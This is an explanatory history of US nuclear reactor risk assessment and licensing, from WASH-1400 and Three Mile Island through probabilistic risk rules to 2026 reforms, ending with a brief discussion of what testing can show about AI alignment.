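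The difference was in what happened after the fuel melted. The team agreed with the ACRS members who had said in 1966 that the containment would eventually fail. But it expected that in most cases the building would hold for some time, while radioactive material settled on the surfaces inside, before the fuel melted through the floor. The soil would then trap much of what escaped. The building could instead burst under pressure and release material into the air, which would be much worse but was less likely. The study estimated that the most likely core melt would kill nobody and cause less than $1 million in damage outside the plant.

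WASH-1400's worst case was 3,300 early deaths and about $14 billion in property damage. That was about as many deaths as in Brookhaven's 1957 worst case and twice the property damage, though for a much larger reactor.

The causes of core melts surprised the experts more than the total probability did. The sudden break of the largest pipe, around which the AEC had built its emergency cooling rules, contributed relatively little. So did the bursting of the reactor vessel, on which Rasmussen had based his estimate of May 1973. Small leaks, routine disturbances, human errors and failures with a shared cause contributed more. This supported General Electric's complaint in the 1960s that small mishaps were being neglected. The team also drew attention to a loss of outside power followed by the failure of a plant's own generators.

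Some of these findings were useful even if the total was wrong. In the pressurized-water plant, the largest contributor to core melts was a problem with check valves, which are meant to let water flow in only one direction. The problem deserved attention whether cores melted once in 2,000 years or once in 200,000, and by 1978 the owners of the affected reactors had dealt with it.

Levine used the results in 1975 to examine the NRC's existing rules. According to Bartel, he found some too strict and others inadequate, including requirements on reactor outages. A regulator who makes every assumption pessimistic can expect some rules to be too strict. The inadequate rules were more troubling, and were possible because the pessimistic assumptions applied only to the accidents on the AEC's list.

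The Atomic Energy Commission's own regulatory staff reviewed the draft in 1974 and called it a "significant breakthrough", but thought it generally overestimated the probability of accidents. Opponents of nuclear power objected to the estimates of harm. Robert Budnitz, a physicist who later helped to review the study, recalled that many of them could not believe most core melts would do so little damage, after the Brookhaven update had led them to expect contamination over an area the size of Pennsylvania.

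### The summary and its comparisons

Few people read the full report, which had eleven appendices, but many more read the executive summary, which had grown out of the section Ramey asked for. Its graphs compared the risk from 100 reactors with the risks from airplane crashes, fires, dam failures and earthquakes. According to the summary, other disasters were about 10,000 times more likely to kill large numbers of people, and an accident at one of the 100 plants was no more likely than a meteor to kill 1,000 people. Ray had told Congress in 1974 that a major accident was about as likely as being dealt four of a kind twice at draw poker.

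The graphs showed only deaths soon after an accident. A footnote explained that comparable figures for later deaths did not exist for other kinds of disaster. But a reactor accident could cause far more later deaths than early ones. The team estimated elsewhere in the summary that an accident with a chance of one in a million per reactor-year would cause 170 fatal cancers a year. Over thirty years, that would be about 5,000 deaths, none of which appeared in the comparison. The team pointed out that these deaths would be hard to detect among the 17,000 cancer deaths expected each year in the same population.

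The comparisons also mixed two kinds of evidence. The figures for airplane crashes came from records of actual crashes, but the reactor figure of 1 in 20,000 depended on the trees and the data the analysts had put into them. American commercial reactors of the types studied had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. By the 3/n calculation, that record could rule out only a rate above about 1 in 67, which is 300 times the study's figure.

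### The Lewis review

In March 1977 Representative Morris Udall of Arizona held a hearing on the study. He told the NRC's chairman, Marcus Rowden, that many people thought it had given a misleading impression of certainty, and asked for an independent group to write a new summary. Rowden offered a technical review of the whole study instead. The NRC appointed seven experts, including past critics and defenders of the study, under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara.

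The main conclusion of *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) was that the reviewers could not tell whether the study's estimated probability of a core melt was too high or too low. But they were certain that the study had understated its uncertainty. Rasmussen's team had said that the true probabilities might be five times higher or lower than its estimates, which would put the probability of a core melt between 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 100,000. The reviewers thought that range was too narrow, but had no time to calculate a better one.

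Some of the errors raised the estimate and others lowered it. The team made accidents look more likely by using cautious assumptions from licensing and by giving operators no credit for improvising in an emergency, as they had during a fire at Browns Ferry in 1975. Its weak treatment of shared failures probably made accidents look less likely, as did any sequence it had missed. Lewis said on television, in *The MacNeil/Lehrer Report*'s *Nuclear Reactors*, that he thought Rasmussen agreed that the study had understated the uncertainty.

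#### Three control rods

The harshest criticism concerned the way the team had estimated shared failures. One example was the chance that three neighboring control rods in a boiling-water reactor would all fail to go in. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 attempts. If the rods failed independently, all three would fail together once in 10^12 attempts. If instead one in every hundred single failures also affected the other rods, all three would fail once in 10^6. The team took these as lower and upper bounds and used their geometric mean:

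√(10^-12 × 10^-6) = 10^-9

Lewis and colleagues replied that nobody had any reason to think the truth lay halfway between the two on this scale. The lower bound was absurd, because it assumed that shared failures did not exist. An ordinary average of the same two figures gives

(10^-12 + 10^-6) / 2 ≈ 5 × 10^-7

which is 500 times higher. The choice between the two averages was arbitrary, and the reviewers wrote that the degree of arbitrariness "boggles the mind". They also criticized the NRC's staff for continuing to defend the calculation.

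The error had a smaller effect on the estimate for a complete failure to shut down. The NRC's staff had one such failure on record, the glued relays at Kahl, in 659 reactor-years. With monthly tests, a failure of that kind would go unnoticed for about two weeks on average, or 1/26 of a year. The chance that the system was broken at any given moment was therefore about 1/659 × 1/26, or 6 × 10^-5. That was four or five times the figure in the Reactor Safety Study. The bad method's estimate was thus off by much less than a factor of 500, though nobody could have known this from the method itself.

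#### Data, models and two reactors

Lewis and colleagues accepted some practices that other critics had attacked, such as the study team's frequent use of experts' opinions where it lacked data. They thought this was reasonable as long as the experts knew the equipment, and pointed out that racetrack odds are also opinions and are quite accurate. They were more worried about opinions on events that nobody had experienced, such as a reactor vessel bursting.

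They also objected that the team had applied its results for two reactors to 98 others without adding any uncertainty for the differences between them. Peach Bottom had a device that automatically stopped the pumps circulating water through the core if the reactor failed to shut down. The team calculated that this device made a core melt after such a failure ten times less likely. Many other boiling-water reactors did not have the device in 1975, and some still lacked it three years later.

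#### Fires, earthquakes and people

The team had concluded that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added almost nothing to the risk, but the reviewers were not convinced. Fires were especially hard to fit into the trees because the trees treat a component as either working or failed, while a fire may be small or large and workers may put it out early or late. To estimate whether the Browns Ferry fire could have melted the core, the team had used a formula that allowed a repair to take any length of time, however short. Lewis and colleagues noted that every repair takes some minimum time.

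People were difficult to model because they made mistakes that started accidents or made them worse, but also stopped accidents in ways no designer had planned. The team found that human error was important but could not measure either effect well. Bartel adds that the study considered accidents only at full power, although operators also have to start reactors, shut them down and refuel them.

#### Peer review and the summary

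The team had received about 90 letters commenting on the draft. Lewis and colleagues found that the team had ignored or evaded some sound criticisms. They conceded that the useful comments had arrived among a great many poor ones, but said that part of the NRC's staff had developed a "siege mentality" and no longer distinguished between them. They also found the report so hard to follow that outside experts could not trace a calculation from beginning to end. This was a serious fault because nobody could check the study's results against experience, which left careful review by other experts as the only test.

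The Lewis report called WASH-1400's executive summary a poor description of the study. The summary did not show the full consequences of an accident or stress the uncertainty in the probabilities, and people had misused it to argue that reactors were acceptably safe. Lewis told the commissioners that the summary was a public statement in favor of reactor safety and should never have been attached to the study.

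#### Support for the method

The reviewers nevertheless considered event trees and fault trees sound and wanted the NRC to use them more. They thought the method was most reliable for comparing accident sequences and finding weak points. An error that affects every sequence equally does not change their order, and even a rough comparison can show where to spend money on research or inspections. They complained that three years after the study had identified small leaks, routine disturbances and human error as important, the NRC's research and regulation still gave them too little attention.

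The physicist Frank von Hippel disagreed with the others on one point in a footnote. He doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience had already shown. By 1978 the largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years, enough to rule out a core-melt rate above about 1 in 100 per reactor-year. The study's estimate was 200 times lower.

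### What the NRC withdrew

The NRC accepted the review in a policy statement of January 18, 1979. In 1975 it had called the study "a soundly based and impressive work". It withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary, said it no longer considered the study's estimate of the overall risk of reactor accidents reliable, and agreed that the study's peer review had been inadequate.

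The commissioners told the staff to use parts of the study where the data were good enough, and supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment in regulation. They did not withdraw the main report or reject the method, so the *New York Times* headline, "Nuclear Agency Revokes Support for Safety Study", was too broad.

Detailed instructions to the staff limited how they could use the study. They could use its probabilities to compare designs or requirements, but not as the main basis for any regulatory decision. They could not use its model of consequences to judge whether a particular site was suitable until the model had been improved and tested. Anyone who compared reactors with other risks had to mention the wide uncertainty and the difficulty of having confidence in estimates far below "the values set by experience". The last point was close to von Hippel's objection. The NRC would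 also attach the Lewis report to every copy of the study it sent out.

The withdrawal changed few existing decisions, because the staff had seldom relied on the study. A staff survey completed in December 1978 found many documents that mentioned the study but only three uses that needed another look. These concerned a proposed breeder reactor at Clinch River in Tennessee, the goal for failed shutdowns, and the reliability of plants' direct-current power. The survey could not show how much the study had influenced the staff's opinions. One employee argued that the study had contributed to bad decisions and to misleading statements to Congress.

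The effect on later work was greater. Murley recalled that the commissioners' decision "had a chilling effect on the staff", according to *The Reactor Safety Study*, Wellock's short history for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Staff members were allowed to use the method, but they had seen the agency publicly disown its best-known result. Their reluctance lasted about two months, until a small leak at Three Mile Island led to a partial meltdown.

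## Three Mile Island and the mixed system that followed

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island stood on an island in the Susquehanna River, about ten miles from Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. Babcock & Wilcox designed the pressurized-water reactor, which produced about 2,770 megawatts of heat. Early on March 28, 1979, about half the core melted. Metropolitan Edison had run the reactor commercially for three months.

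### From a blocked filter to a melted core

According to Walker's *Three Mile Island* (2004), the accident began during routine work to clear a blockage in the equipment that purified water for the steam generators. At 4:00 a.m. that equipment's pumps stopped, for reasons nobody has established, and a second later the main feedwater pumps stopped too. Backup pumps started, but their water couldn't reach the steam generators because someone had mistakenly left two valves closed. With less heat leaving the coolant, its pressure rose. After three seconds a relief valve opened to lower the pressure, and after eight seconds the control rods dropped and stopped the chain reaction.

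The relief valve should have closed ten seconds after it opened, but it stuck open, and coolant escaped through it for two hours and twenty minutes.

A light in the control room was meant to show whether this valve was open, but it showed only whether current was flowing to open it. The light was off, so the operators assumed the valve had closed. They could have learned otherwise from a pressure gauge on the tank that caught the escaping water, but it was behind the seven-foot instrument panels. More than a hundred warning lights were flashing, with nothing to distinguish the urgent from the trivial. Craig Faust, one of the operators, later said he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away.

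No instrument showed how much water was in the core, so the operators judged it from the level in the pressurizer, a tall tank connected to the coolant system and normally partly filled with water, with steam above it. Because the open valve was on top of this tank, water rose through the tank on its way out, and the level looked high while the core was losing coolant.

After about two minutes the emergency pumps started automatically and injected about a thousand gallons a minute, enough to replace what was escaping. The operators had learned in training never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because without the steam cushion they could lose control of the pressure. So at four and a half minutes the shift foreman had one emergency pump shut off and the other cut back sharply.

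The four large pumps that circulated coolant through the core began to shake as steam mixed with the water. The operators, again following their training, stopped two of them at 5:14 and the other two at 5:41. The fuel was still producing about 33 megawatts, according to the 1955 formula for heat after shutdown. The water level soon fell below the top of the core. At 6:22 a supervisor who had just arrived for the next shift suspected the relief valve and ordered a second valve behind it closed. More than a third of the coolant, about 32,000 gallons, had escaped by then, and nobody replaced it promptly.

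| Time from the start | Event | What licensing analyses assumed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | Main feedwater stops | The same event, as an expected disturbance |
| First minute | Two closed valves block the backup feedwater | One failure at most, leaving a working backup |
| 8 seconds | Control rods stop the chain reaction | The same |
| 13 seconds | The relief valve sticks open | A small leak, though large pipe breaks received much more study |
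| 2 minutes | Emergency pumps start | The same |
| 4.5 minutes | Operators cut back the emergency water | Emergency cooling continues |
| 74 to 101 minutes | Operators stop the coolant pumps | The pumps may stop, but emergency water still reaches the core |
| After about 2 hours | Fuel melts and cladding reacts with steam | Cladding stays below 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit and makes at most 1 percent of the possible hydrogen |

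Parts of the core reached 4,000 degrees or more, and later studies concluded that nearly half the cladding metal had reacted. The equipment built for the design-basis accidents worked, and those accidents included the first disturbance and a leak of this size, but not several failures in a row or operators turning off a working safety system because of misleading instruments and training. Walker notes that any one of three actions in the first hundred minutes would have kept the core covered: closing the relief valve, leaving the emergency pumps alone or keeping the coolant pumps running.

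### The same valve at Davis-Besse

Nearly the same accident had happened on September 24, 1977, at Davis-Besse, another Babcock & Wilcox plant, in Ohio. Feedwater failed, the relief valve stuck open, and the operators turned off emergency cooling pumps because they misread the state of the core. After twenty-two minutes, one of them realized the relief valve was open and closed the valve behind it. The reactor had been running at 9 percent of full power, so there was roughly a tenth as much heat to remove as there would be at Three Mile Island.

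Safety experts at Babcock & Wilcox drafted a memorandum warning the owners of all the company's plants not to shut off emergency cooling. They thought it "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the same mistake under other conditions would have led to a serious loss of coolant. The memorandum drew little attention inside the company, which never sent the warning. Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority who also advised the ACRS, had separately worked out on paper that a pressurizer could look full after a small leak while the core was losing water. Babcock & Wilcox had his analysis in 1978.

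Three NRC offices looked into Davis-Besse and decided that it raised no safety problem for other plants. James Creswell, a regional inspector, disagreed. In early March 1979 he took his concerns to two of the commissioners. On March 29, the day after the Three Mile Island accident, one of them, John Ahearne, asked the staff for a report.

The 1977 event was therefore a warning that did not depend on a probability estimate. It caused no damage, so it was easy to treat the problem as solved. A reviewer who asked what would have happened at full power would have identified the accident that occurred in 1979.

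### What the containment held

The containment building did most of what its designers intended. At 1:50 that afternoon, hydrogen from the damaged fuel burned inside it and raised the pressure by about 28 pounds per square inch, roughly half of what the building was designed to withstand. The fuel stayed in the reactor vessel. Years later engineers found that about 20 tons of molten material had flowed to the bottom of the vessel, where water cooled it before it could melt through. The accident therefore did not show whether a molten core would break the containment, as was feared in 1966.

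A different type of containment building might not have survived the burning hydrogen. The NRC's *No Undue Risk*, a history of safety improvements at operating plants, notes that the smaller Mark I containments, used at many General Electric reactors, proved vulnerable to burning gas. The NRC later made their owners fill them with nitrogen so that hydrogen could not ignite.

Radioactive material escaped by a path that the 1962 siting calculation had left out. Pipes that cleaned the coolant in normal operation carried it out of the containment into an auxiliary building, which was not designed to hold the contents of damaged fuel. From there, several million curies of xenon and krypton reached the air, but only about 15 curies of iodine-131. The 1962 method would have predicted a leak of about 200,000 curies of iodine-131 from a reactor of this size. That figure rests on the assumption that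 a quarter of the core's iodine would stay in the air inside the containment, but at Three Mile Island nearly all of it dissolved in water or stuck to surfaces.

The NRC estimated that the two million people nearest the plant received about 1 millirem each on average, and that nobody at the edge of the site could have received more than 100 millirem. The higher figure is 1/250 of the 25 rem in the siting rule. Both figures are reconstructions, because the monitor on the plant's exhaust stack went off its scale early on. Some researchers have argued that the doses were higher.

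The pessimistic assumptions about iodine had given the plant's neighbors a very large safety margin, although the accident unfolded differently from the one assumed in licensing. The emergency plan had less margin because it covered only the low population zone, which extended two miles from the plant. On March 30 Governor Richard Thornburgh advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave, and well over 100,000 people left. The NRC then required emergency plans for ten miles around every plant.

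### One melted core and the estimates

American power reactors had run for a little over 400 reactor-years by March 1979, according to the presidential commission that investigated the accident. The Reactor Safety Study's estimate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, from which the NRC had distanced itself two months earlier, implied

400 × 1/20,000 = 0.02

or a 1 in 50 chance of at least one melt by that date. The table gives the chance for several rates, including the two ends of the study's own range of uncertainty. Its last column uses the figure of almost 4,000 reactor-years by the end of 2025 from Balch & Bingham's *NRC Proposes Key Changes to Reactor Licensing Regulations* (2026). American light-water power reactors have had no other core melt in that time.

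| True rate of core melts | Chance of at least one in 400 reactor-years | Chance of no more than one in 4,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 percent | 99.9 percent |
| 1 in 20,000 | 2 percent | 98 percent |
| 1 in 4,000 | 10 percent | 74 percent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 33 percent | 9 percent |
| 1 in 400 | 63 percent | 0.05 percent |

An event with a 2 percent chance is surprising but does not refute the estimate. Someone who thought rates of 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 4,000 equally likely before the accident should have favored 1 in 4,000 by about five to one afterward. Anyone who took the accident to show a rate of 1 in 400 would have been badly wrong about the following decades, unless the changes made after 1979 greatly reduced the rate. Those changes presumably reduced it somewhat, so the two columns cannot simply be pooled.

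It is also debatable whether the accident counts as a core melt in the study's sense. Rasmussen's team meant a core that melts through its vessel, and this one did not. The team also had not studied a Babcock & Wilcox plant, where stuck relief valves were a chronic problem. Its ranking of dangers held up better than its overall estimate, since the accident combined a small leak, a routine disturbance and human error, which the team had ranked high.

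### Two inquiries

A commission appointed by President Jimmy Carter and led by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, reported in October 1979. It concluded that the equipment was good enough to have kept the event minor if people had not interfered with it. But it did not put most of the blame on the operators, who had poor training, confusing procedures and a badly designed control room. Walker agrees, and notes that the operators had scored above the national average on the NRC's examinations, which tested routine tasks and memorized material more than the ability to diagnose an unfamiliar fault.

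Kemeny's commission blamed the attitudes of regulators and companies, who after years without a serious accident had come to assume that nuclear plants were safe and equated safety with meeting regulations. Reviewers had concentrated on large, fast accidents that equipment must handle by itself, and had neglected slow ones in which people have time to make things better or worse. The commission wanted accredited training for operators, better control rooms, and continuing studies of the probability and consequences of accidents, especially small leaks, multiple failures and human errors. It also wanted a single administrator to replace the NRC's five commissioners.

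The NRC hired Mitchell Rogovin, a Washington lawyer, to lead its own inquiry. In his report of January 1980, he was just as harsh about the agency's management and also recommended putting one person in charge. His group went further on method. They thought the design-basis accidents left out too much, and wanted the NRC to rely heavily on quantitative risk analysis to decide which accident sequences deserved attention.

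Carter kept the five commissioners but gave the chairman more authority. The utilities set up an institute to inspect one another's plants and training. The NRC placed resident inspectors at every commercial plant and ordered many changes, including indicators that showed a relief valve's real position, instruments to warn of a core short of cooling, training on simulators, and an engineer on each shift to advise the operators. Most of these were new fixed requirements meant to prevent a repeat of the accident. The NRC could set them without estimating probabilities, and some, such as the valve indicator, were so cheap and obviously useful that a calculation would have added nothing.

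### Probability enters the rules

The inquiries restored the standing of the NRC's risk analysts. According to Bartel, probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) now plays a major part in the agency's decisions, alongside qualitative engineering judgment. PRA took almost twenty years to gain that role.

Critics wanted the reactors at Indian Point and at Zion, near Chicago, closed because they were so close to large cities. In response, the plants' owners were among the first to commission complete risk assessments of their own plants. Their analysts found that earthquakes, fires and high winds could contribute much of the risk. Rasmussen's team had dismissed earthquakes and fires.

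#### The safety goals of 1986

In August 1986 the commissioners finally said how safe a plant should be. An average person living within a mile should face a risk of dying promptly in a reactor accident of no more than 0.1 percent of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the added risk of fatal cancer should be no more than 0.1 percent of the risk from all other causes. About 1 American in 2,000 died in an accident each year, and about 1 in 500 died of cancer. The goals therefore came to roughly

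- 1/2,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 prompt death in 2 million people a year
- 1/500 × 1/1,000 = 1 fatal cancer in 500,000 people a year

Nobody could measure such rates, so the NRC's staff worked with two substitute limits, one of core damage no more than once in 10,000 reactor-years and one of a large early release no more than once in 100,000. If a person within a mile had a 1 in 20 chance of dying in such a release, a reactor at the release limit would just meet the first goal. Confirming even the core-damage limit from a record with no core damage would take 30,000 reactor-years by the 3/n calculation. The commissioners used the goals to judge whether the rules as a whole were strict enough, and did not make meeting the goals a condition of any license.

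#### The blackout rule of 1988

Studies after Rasmussen's found that the main risk at some plants was a station blackout, in which a plant loses both outside power and its own diesel generators. No deterministic review had required companies to plan for one, because it happens only if both power sources fail.

The NRC's rule of June 1988 required every plant to be able to cool its core through a blackout of a set length, usually four or eight hours. The length depended on the number and reliability of the plant's diesel generators, and on how often and for how long the local grid failed. The agency used probabilities to decide that blackouts mattered and to estimate how long one might last, then turned the result into a fixed requirement that an inspector could check.

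The test also had a limit. In 2011 a tsunami at Fukushima in Japan cut off power to several reactors for days. No American plant had been required to withstand such a loss. The tsunami flooded diesel generators and switchgear together, so data on how often single generators failed to start would have given little warning.

#### Five plants studied again

NUREG-1150, published in 1990, replaced the Reactor Safety Study as the NRC's main estimate of risk. It covered five plants, including the two that Rasmussen's team had examined. The analysts used a formal procedure to question panels of experts, recorded their disagreements and carried the uncertainty through to the final results. These methods addressed some of the Lewis committee's complaints.

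Core damage at Surry from failures inside the plant was estimated at about once in 25,000 reactor-years, close to the old estimate for an average plant. The risk from earthquakes was harder to estimate. Two groups of specialists had estimated how often strong shaking would occur at the site, and earthquakes would cause core damage about once in 9,000 reactor-years using one group's figures and about once in 40,000 using the other's. Fifteen years of better methods had made the estimate easier to trace and its uncertainty easier to see, but the uncertainty was still not small.

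#### The policy of 1995 and the guide of 1998

In 1995 the commissioners told the staff to use PRA in all regulatory matters, as far as the methods and data allowed, to complement deterministic analysis and support defense in depth. In 1998, Regulatory Guide 1.174 set out how a company could use PRA to support a proposed change to the terms of its license. The change had to meet existing regulations, preserve defense in depth, keep sufficient safety margins, add little risk and allow the company to monitor its effects.

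The NRC set numerical limits for "little risk." It would normally consider a change that raised the frequency of core damage by less than 1 in a million per reactor-year. It would accept a larger increase, up to 1 in 100,000, only if the plant's total stayed below about 1 in 10,000. The limits for a large early release were ten times lower.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a plant's core-damage frequency is 30 in a million per reactor-year, and that testing a pump less often would raise it to 30.5. That increase is well within the acceptable range. Now suppose the owner wants to remove the containment sprays and calculates an equally small increase. This proposal still fails, because it removes a layer of protection that the calculation may have undervalued.

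### Why the fixed limits survived

The design-basis accidents, the single-failure criterion, the 2,200-degree limit on cladding and the 25-rem siting dose all remained after the change. In 1988 the NRC let companies replace some of the pessimistic assumptions about emergency cooling with realistic ones, provided they calculated the uncertainty, but it kept the temperature limit. In the 2000s the staff tried to relax the requirements for the largest pipe breaks because they were so unlikely. The commission dropped the proposed rule in 2016, fifty years after the debate that had made such breaks central to reactor design.

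One reason was that a hundred reactors had licenses built on deterministic analysis, and an inspector can check a temperature limit or count the pumps more easily than audit thousands of branches in a fault tree. Another was that analysts leave out failures they have not imagined, as General Electric had found at Hanford. A containment building protects people from some of those failures, but an analyst cannot credit it for accidents missing from the model. Two risk assessments of the same plant can also differ by more than the effect of the change under review, as the earthquake figures for Surry show.

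PRA was better at finding accidents that the fixed list had missed and at showing which requirements did little for safety. The NRC's mixed system used it for both purposes and kept the older tests as minimum requirements. That choice was cautious and cost money, which led to a long argument with the industry.

### What the requirements cost

Well before 1979, utilities complained that many added requirements were expensive and of uncertain benefit. *No Undue Risk* reports that by 1976, fourteen years after the small Humboldt Bay reactor in California started up, regulators had ordered 22 upgrades there for general safety issues and 42 for problems specific to its design. After Three Mile Island, such orders multiplied while dozens of plants were still under construction, so companies tore out finished work and paid interest during the delays. Plants completed in the late 1980s cost several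 times as much as those completed in the early 1970s, even after adjusting for inflation.

Regulation explains only part of that increase. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) attributed more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" costs such as engineering services and the supervision of labor. It also found that the cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. Critics of the NRC can argue that changing rules were one cause of the extra engineering and supervision, but neither they nor the study can fully separate the effect of the rules from other causes. Orders for new plants had also collapsed before the accident, as demand for electricity slowed and interest rates rose.

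The benefits are harder to measure because the accidents in question are too rare to show up in the record. The NRC's history describes today's plants as safer and more reliable than when they opened. The agency is judging its own work, but some of the supporting evidence doesn't depend on a risk model. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer, and the plants' output rose from less than 60 percent of its potential around 1980 to about 90 percent in the 2000s. Better maintenance and management probably contributed more to these gains than added hardware did.

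The accident is the strongest part of the reply. It hurt almost nobody outside the plant, but it destroyed a nearly new reactor, and the cleanup lasted until 1993 and cost about $1 billion. An indicator showing the valve's true position, or the letter that Babcock & Wilcox did not send, would have cost almost nothing by comparison.

The charge is truer of particular requirements than of the requirements as a whole. A regulator that never removes a requirement will accumulate some that are too strict, and Levine had found examples in 1975. Since the 1980s the NRC has generally had to show that a new requirement for existing plants would add substantially to safety and justify its cost, unless the requirement was needed for adequate protection of the public. Until recently the agency had no comparable routine for reviewing old requirements.

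### Licensing in 2026

President Donald Trump ordered such a review on May 23, 2025. Executive Order 14300 required the NRC to rewrite its regulations, decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and create a process for licensing small reactors in large numbers. In the order, Trump accused the agency of guarding against remote risks without regard for the cost.

#### Part 53 and risk models for new designs

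The NRC (2026) announced its first new licensing framework in decades on March 25. Congress had asked for it in 2019, long before the order. The rule, Part 53, took effect on April 29, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*. Companies may use it or either of the two older routes, Parts 50 and 52. Part 53 suits any type of reactor and lets designers use risk analysis to decide which protections a plant needs, provided they build robust risk models. Nuclear Engineering International reports that NRC officials expect reviews to take 18 months or less and applications to cost perhaps half as much.

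In the American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, NRC chairman Ho Nieh defended the change by saying that the old rules came from a time when regulators "did not know as much about the technology" and lacked today's analytical tools. Regulators do know more now about water-cooled reactors, which have run for almost 4,000 reactor-years in the United States. Reactors cooled with molten salt or sodium have run for far less time, so their designers may have worse data on how often parts fail than Rasmussen's team had, even though their software is better.

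#### Bounding accidents for microreactors

The NRC has proposed going back to the method of the 1950s for very small reactors. Its draft rule, Part 57, would let an applicant establish safety with either a maximum credible accident or a maximum hypothetical accident. *Proposed 10 CFR Part 57* (Dickson, Balazik and Kennedy, 2026) defines a hypothetical accident as a severe release that is physically possible, whatever its probability. A credible accident also takes account of the plant's technology and safety systems. In both cases, the applicant would assume a damaged core, the highest leak rate, unfavorable weather and an unprotected person in the middle of the cloud.

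That person must receive no more than 1 rem over the whole accident. Canary Media's *Top US nuclear regulator is rewriting its rules for new era* compares this with 25 rem for traditional reactors. The same release would need a boundary about 8.5 times as far away to meet the lower dose, based on the scaling in the 1962 siting document, so the rule favors reactors that have little radioactive material to release. A second limit allows no more than 10 metric tons of uranium, plutonium and thorium in each reactor. The reactor must also remove its leftover heat without active equipment. One official told Power Magazine that the risk would be closer to that of existing research reactors.

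This is a good use of a bounding accident. If the worst physically possible release would do little harm, nobody needs to know how likely it is, and a new design's lack of failure data matters much less. The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favors nuclear power, supports the proposal in *Part 57* as a way to match the regulatory burden to the actual risk. The argument is weaker when an applicant chooses the credible accident instead, because reviewers must then again judge safety systems that have little operating history.

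Some details reflect what the NRC learned from earlier cases. If several reactors share safety equipment, or one earthquake could damage them all, the applicant must add up their releases. The applicant must also submit its final design before construction, with one hearing and one review by the ACRS. At the Fermi plant, safety questions were left for a second stage, when the money had already been spent.

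The treatment of operators is less reassuring. If the reactor can stay below 1 rem without any operator action, its owner may train and appoint operators under a general license, without the NRC examining them individually. The emergency cooling at Three Mile Island also needed no operator action, but the operators turned it off. Dickson and colleagues do mention credible operator and maintenance errors in the proposed fitness-for-duty rules. An equally explicit test in the operator licensing rules would directly address the 1979 mistake. The NRC estimated that it would publish the final rule on December 1, 2026, but had apparently not announced one by that week.

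#### Other changes and their critics

On July 1 the NRC proposed a wider revision of more than 550 pages. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) reports that Nieh said it would remove "unnecessary conservatism" and that the agency estimated savings of up to $1.86 billion. Under the proposal, plant owners could use quantitative risk results to show that a modification needs no prior approval. Companies could also build in more populated areas if they compared the risks and benefits to society. The AEC had faced the question of whether to allow reactors in populated areas in 1962, at Ravenswood. Another proposal followed on September 11, covering both existing and new plants.

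The NRC has finished two other changes. In October it allowed applicants to rely on data from reactors tested by the Energy Department or the Defense Department (now called the Department of War). Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test* (2026) reports that applicants must identify any differences from the tested reactor in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. The change gives companies a reason to build prototypes, which the ACRS had wanted for the Fermi reactor.

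On November 12 the agency announced a rule that narrows the ACRS's reviews to safety-significant matters, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technology, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported it. Experts' time is scarce, and a full review of the tenth identical plant would probably add little. But reviewing a copied design can still reveal a new problem. The committee recognized the meltdown problem in 1966 through two plants, and one of them, Dresden 3, was a copy. The new rule covers emerging safety issues, so much will depend on who decides what qualifies as one.

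The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argued in *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) that the government's broader program was weakening nuclear safety to supply electricity to AI data centers. It objected to fixed deadlines, to routes through other departments that avoid a full NRC review, and to the use of generative AI to write licensing documents. Nieh responded to such criticism in the American Nuclear Society's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC*, saying that the agency was making its rules clearer and "not lowering the bar on our safety standards".

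The objection to deadlines is the most persuasive. A fixed limit of 18 months is reasonable for a familiar design or for a reactor too small to do much harm. For a large, unfamiliar reactor, reviewers may reach the deadline with important tests unfinished, as the AEC did with emergency cooling in 1971. They can still refuse the license or require a more remote site and lower power, but a deadline is safe only if they are willing to do so.

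## Evidence about AI alignment and the rules that rely on it in 2026

Engineers can measure how hot a reactor's fuel gets or how much water a pump delivers, but nobody can yet measure whether an advanced AI system is aligned, meaning that it will behave as its developers intend in situations they have not tested. In December 2026, a regulator deciding whether a company may release such a system would have many test results, a few investigations of incidents, and the company's own argument that the risk is low.

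### Models and training runs

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Today's frontier models are neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers, which determine how the model responds to an input. The developer sets these numbers in a training run. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict an enormous amount of text. In later stages, the developer rewards it for completing tasks, answering helpfully and refusing harmful requests. The finished model can work as an agent, which means it pursues a goal by choosing and taking a series of actions, such as running programs or sending messages.

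A developer shapes a model's behavior by choosing examples and rewards, not by writing rules line by line. Many different settings of the model's parameters could do equally well on those examples and rewards yet produce different behavior elsewhere. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed how this can happen by training models on documents describing the values the models should have, then giving them alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values depending on which documents they had seen earlier, so an inspector who examined only the alignment training would have missed the cause.

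### What a clean test record supports

Developers can test an AI model far more often than anyone can test a reactor under accident conditions. By the 3/n calculation used earlier for reactors, 10,000 tests without a failure show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 3,300. If people used the model 10 million times a day (an invented figure), there could still be up to 3,000 failures a day. A million tests without a failure would lower that limit to 30 a day, and a large company could afford to run them.

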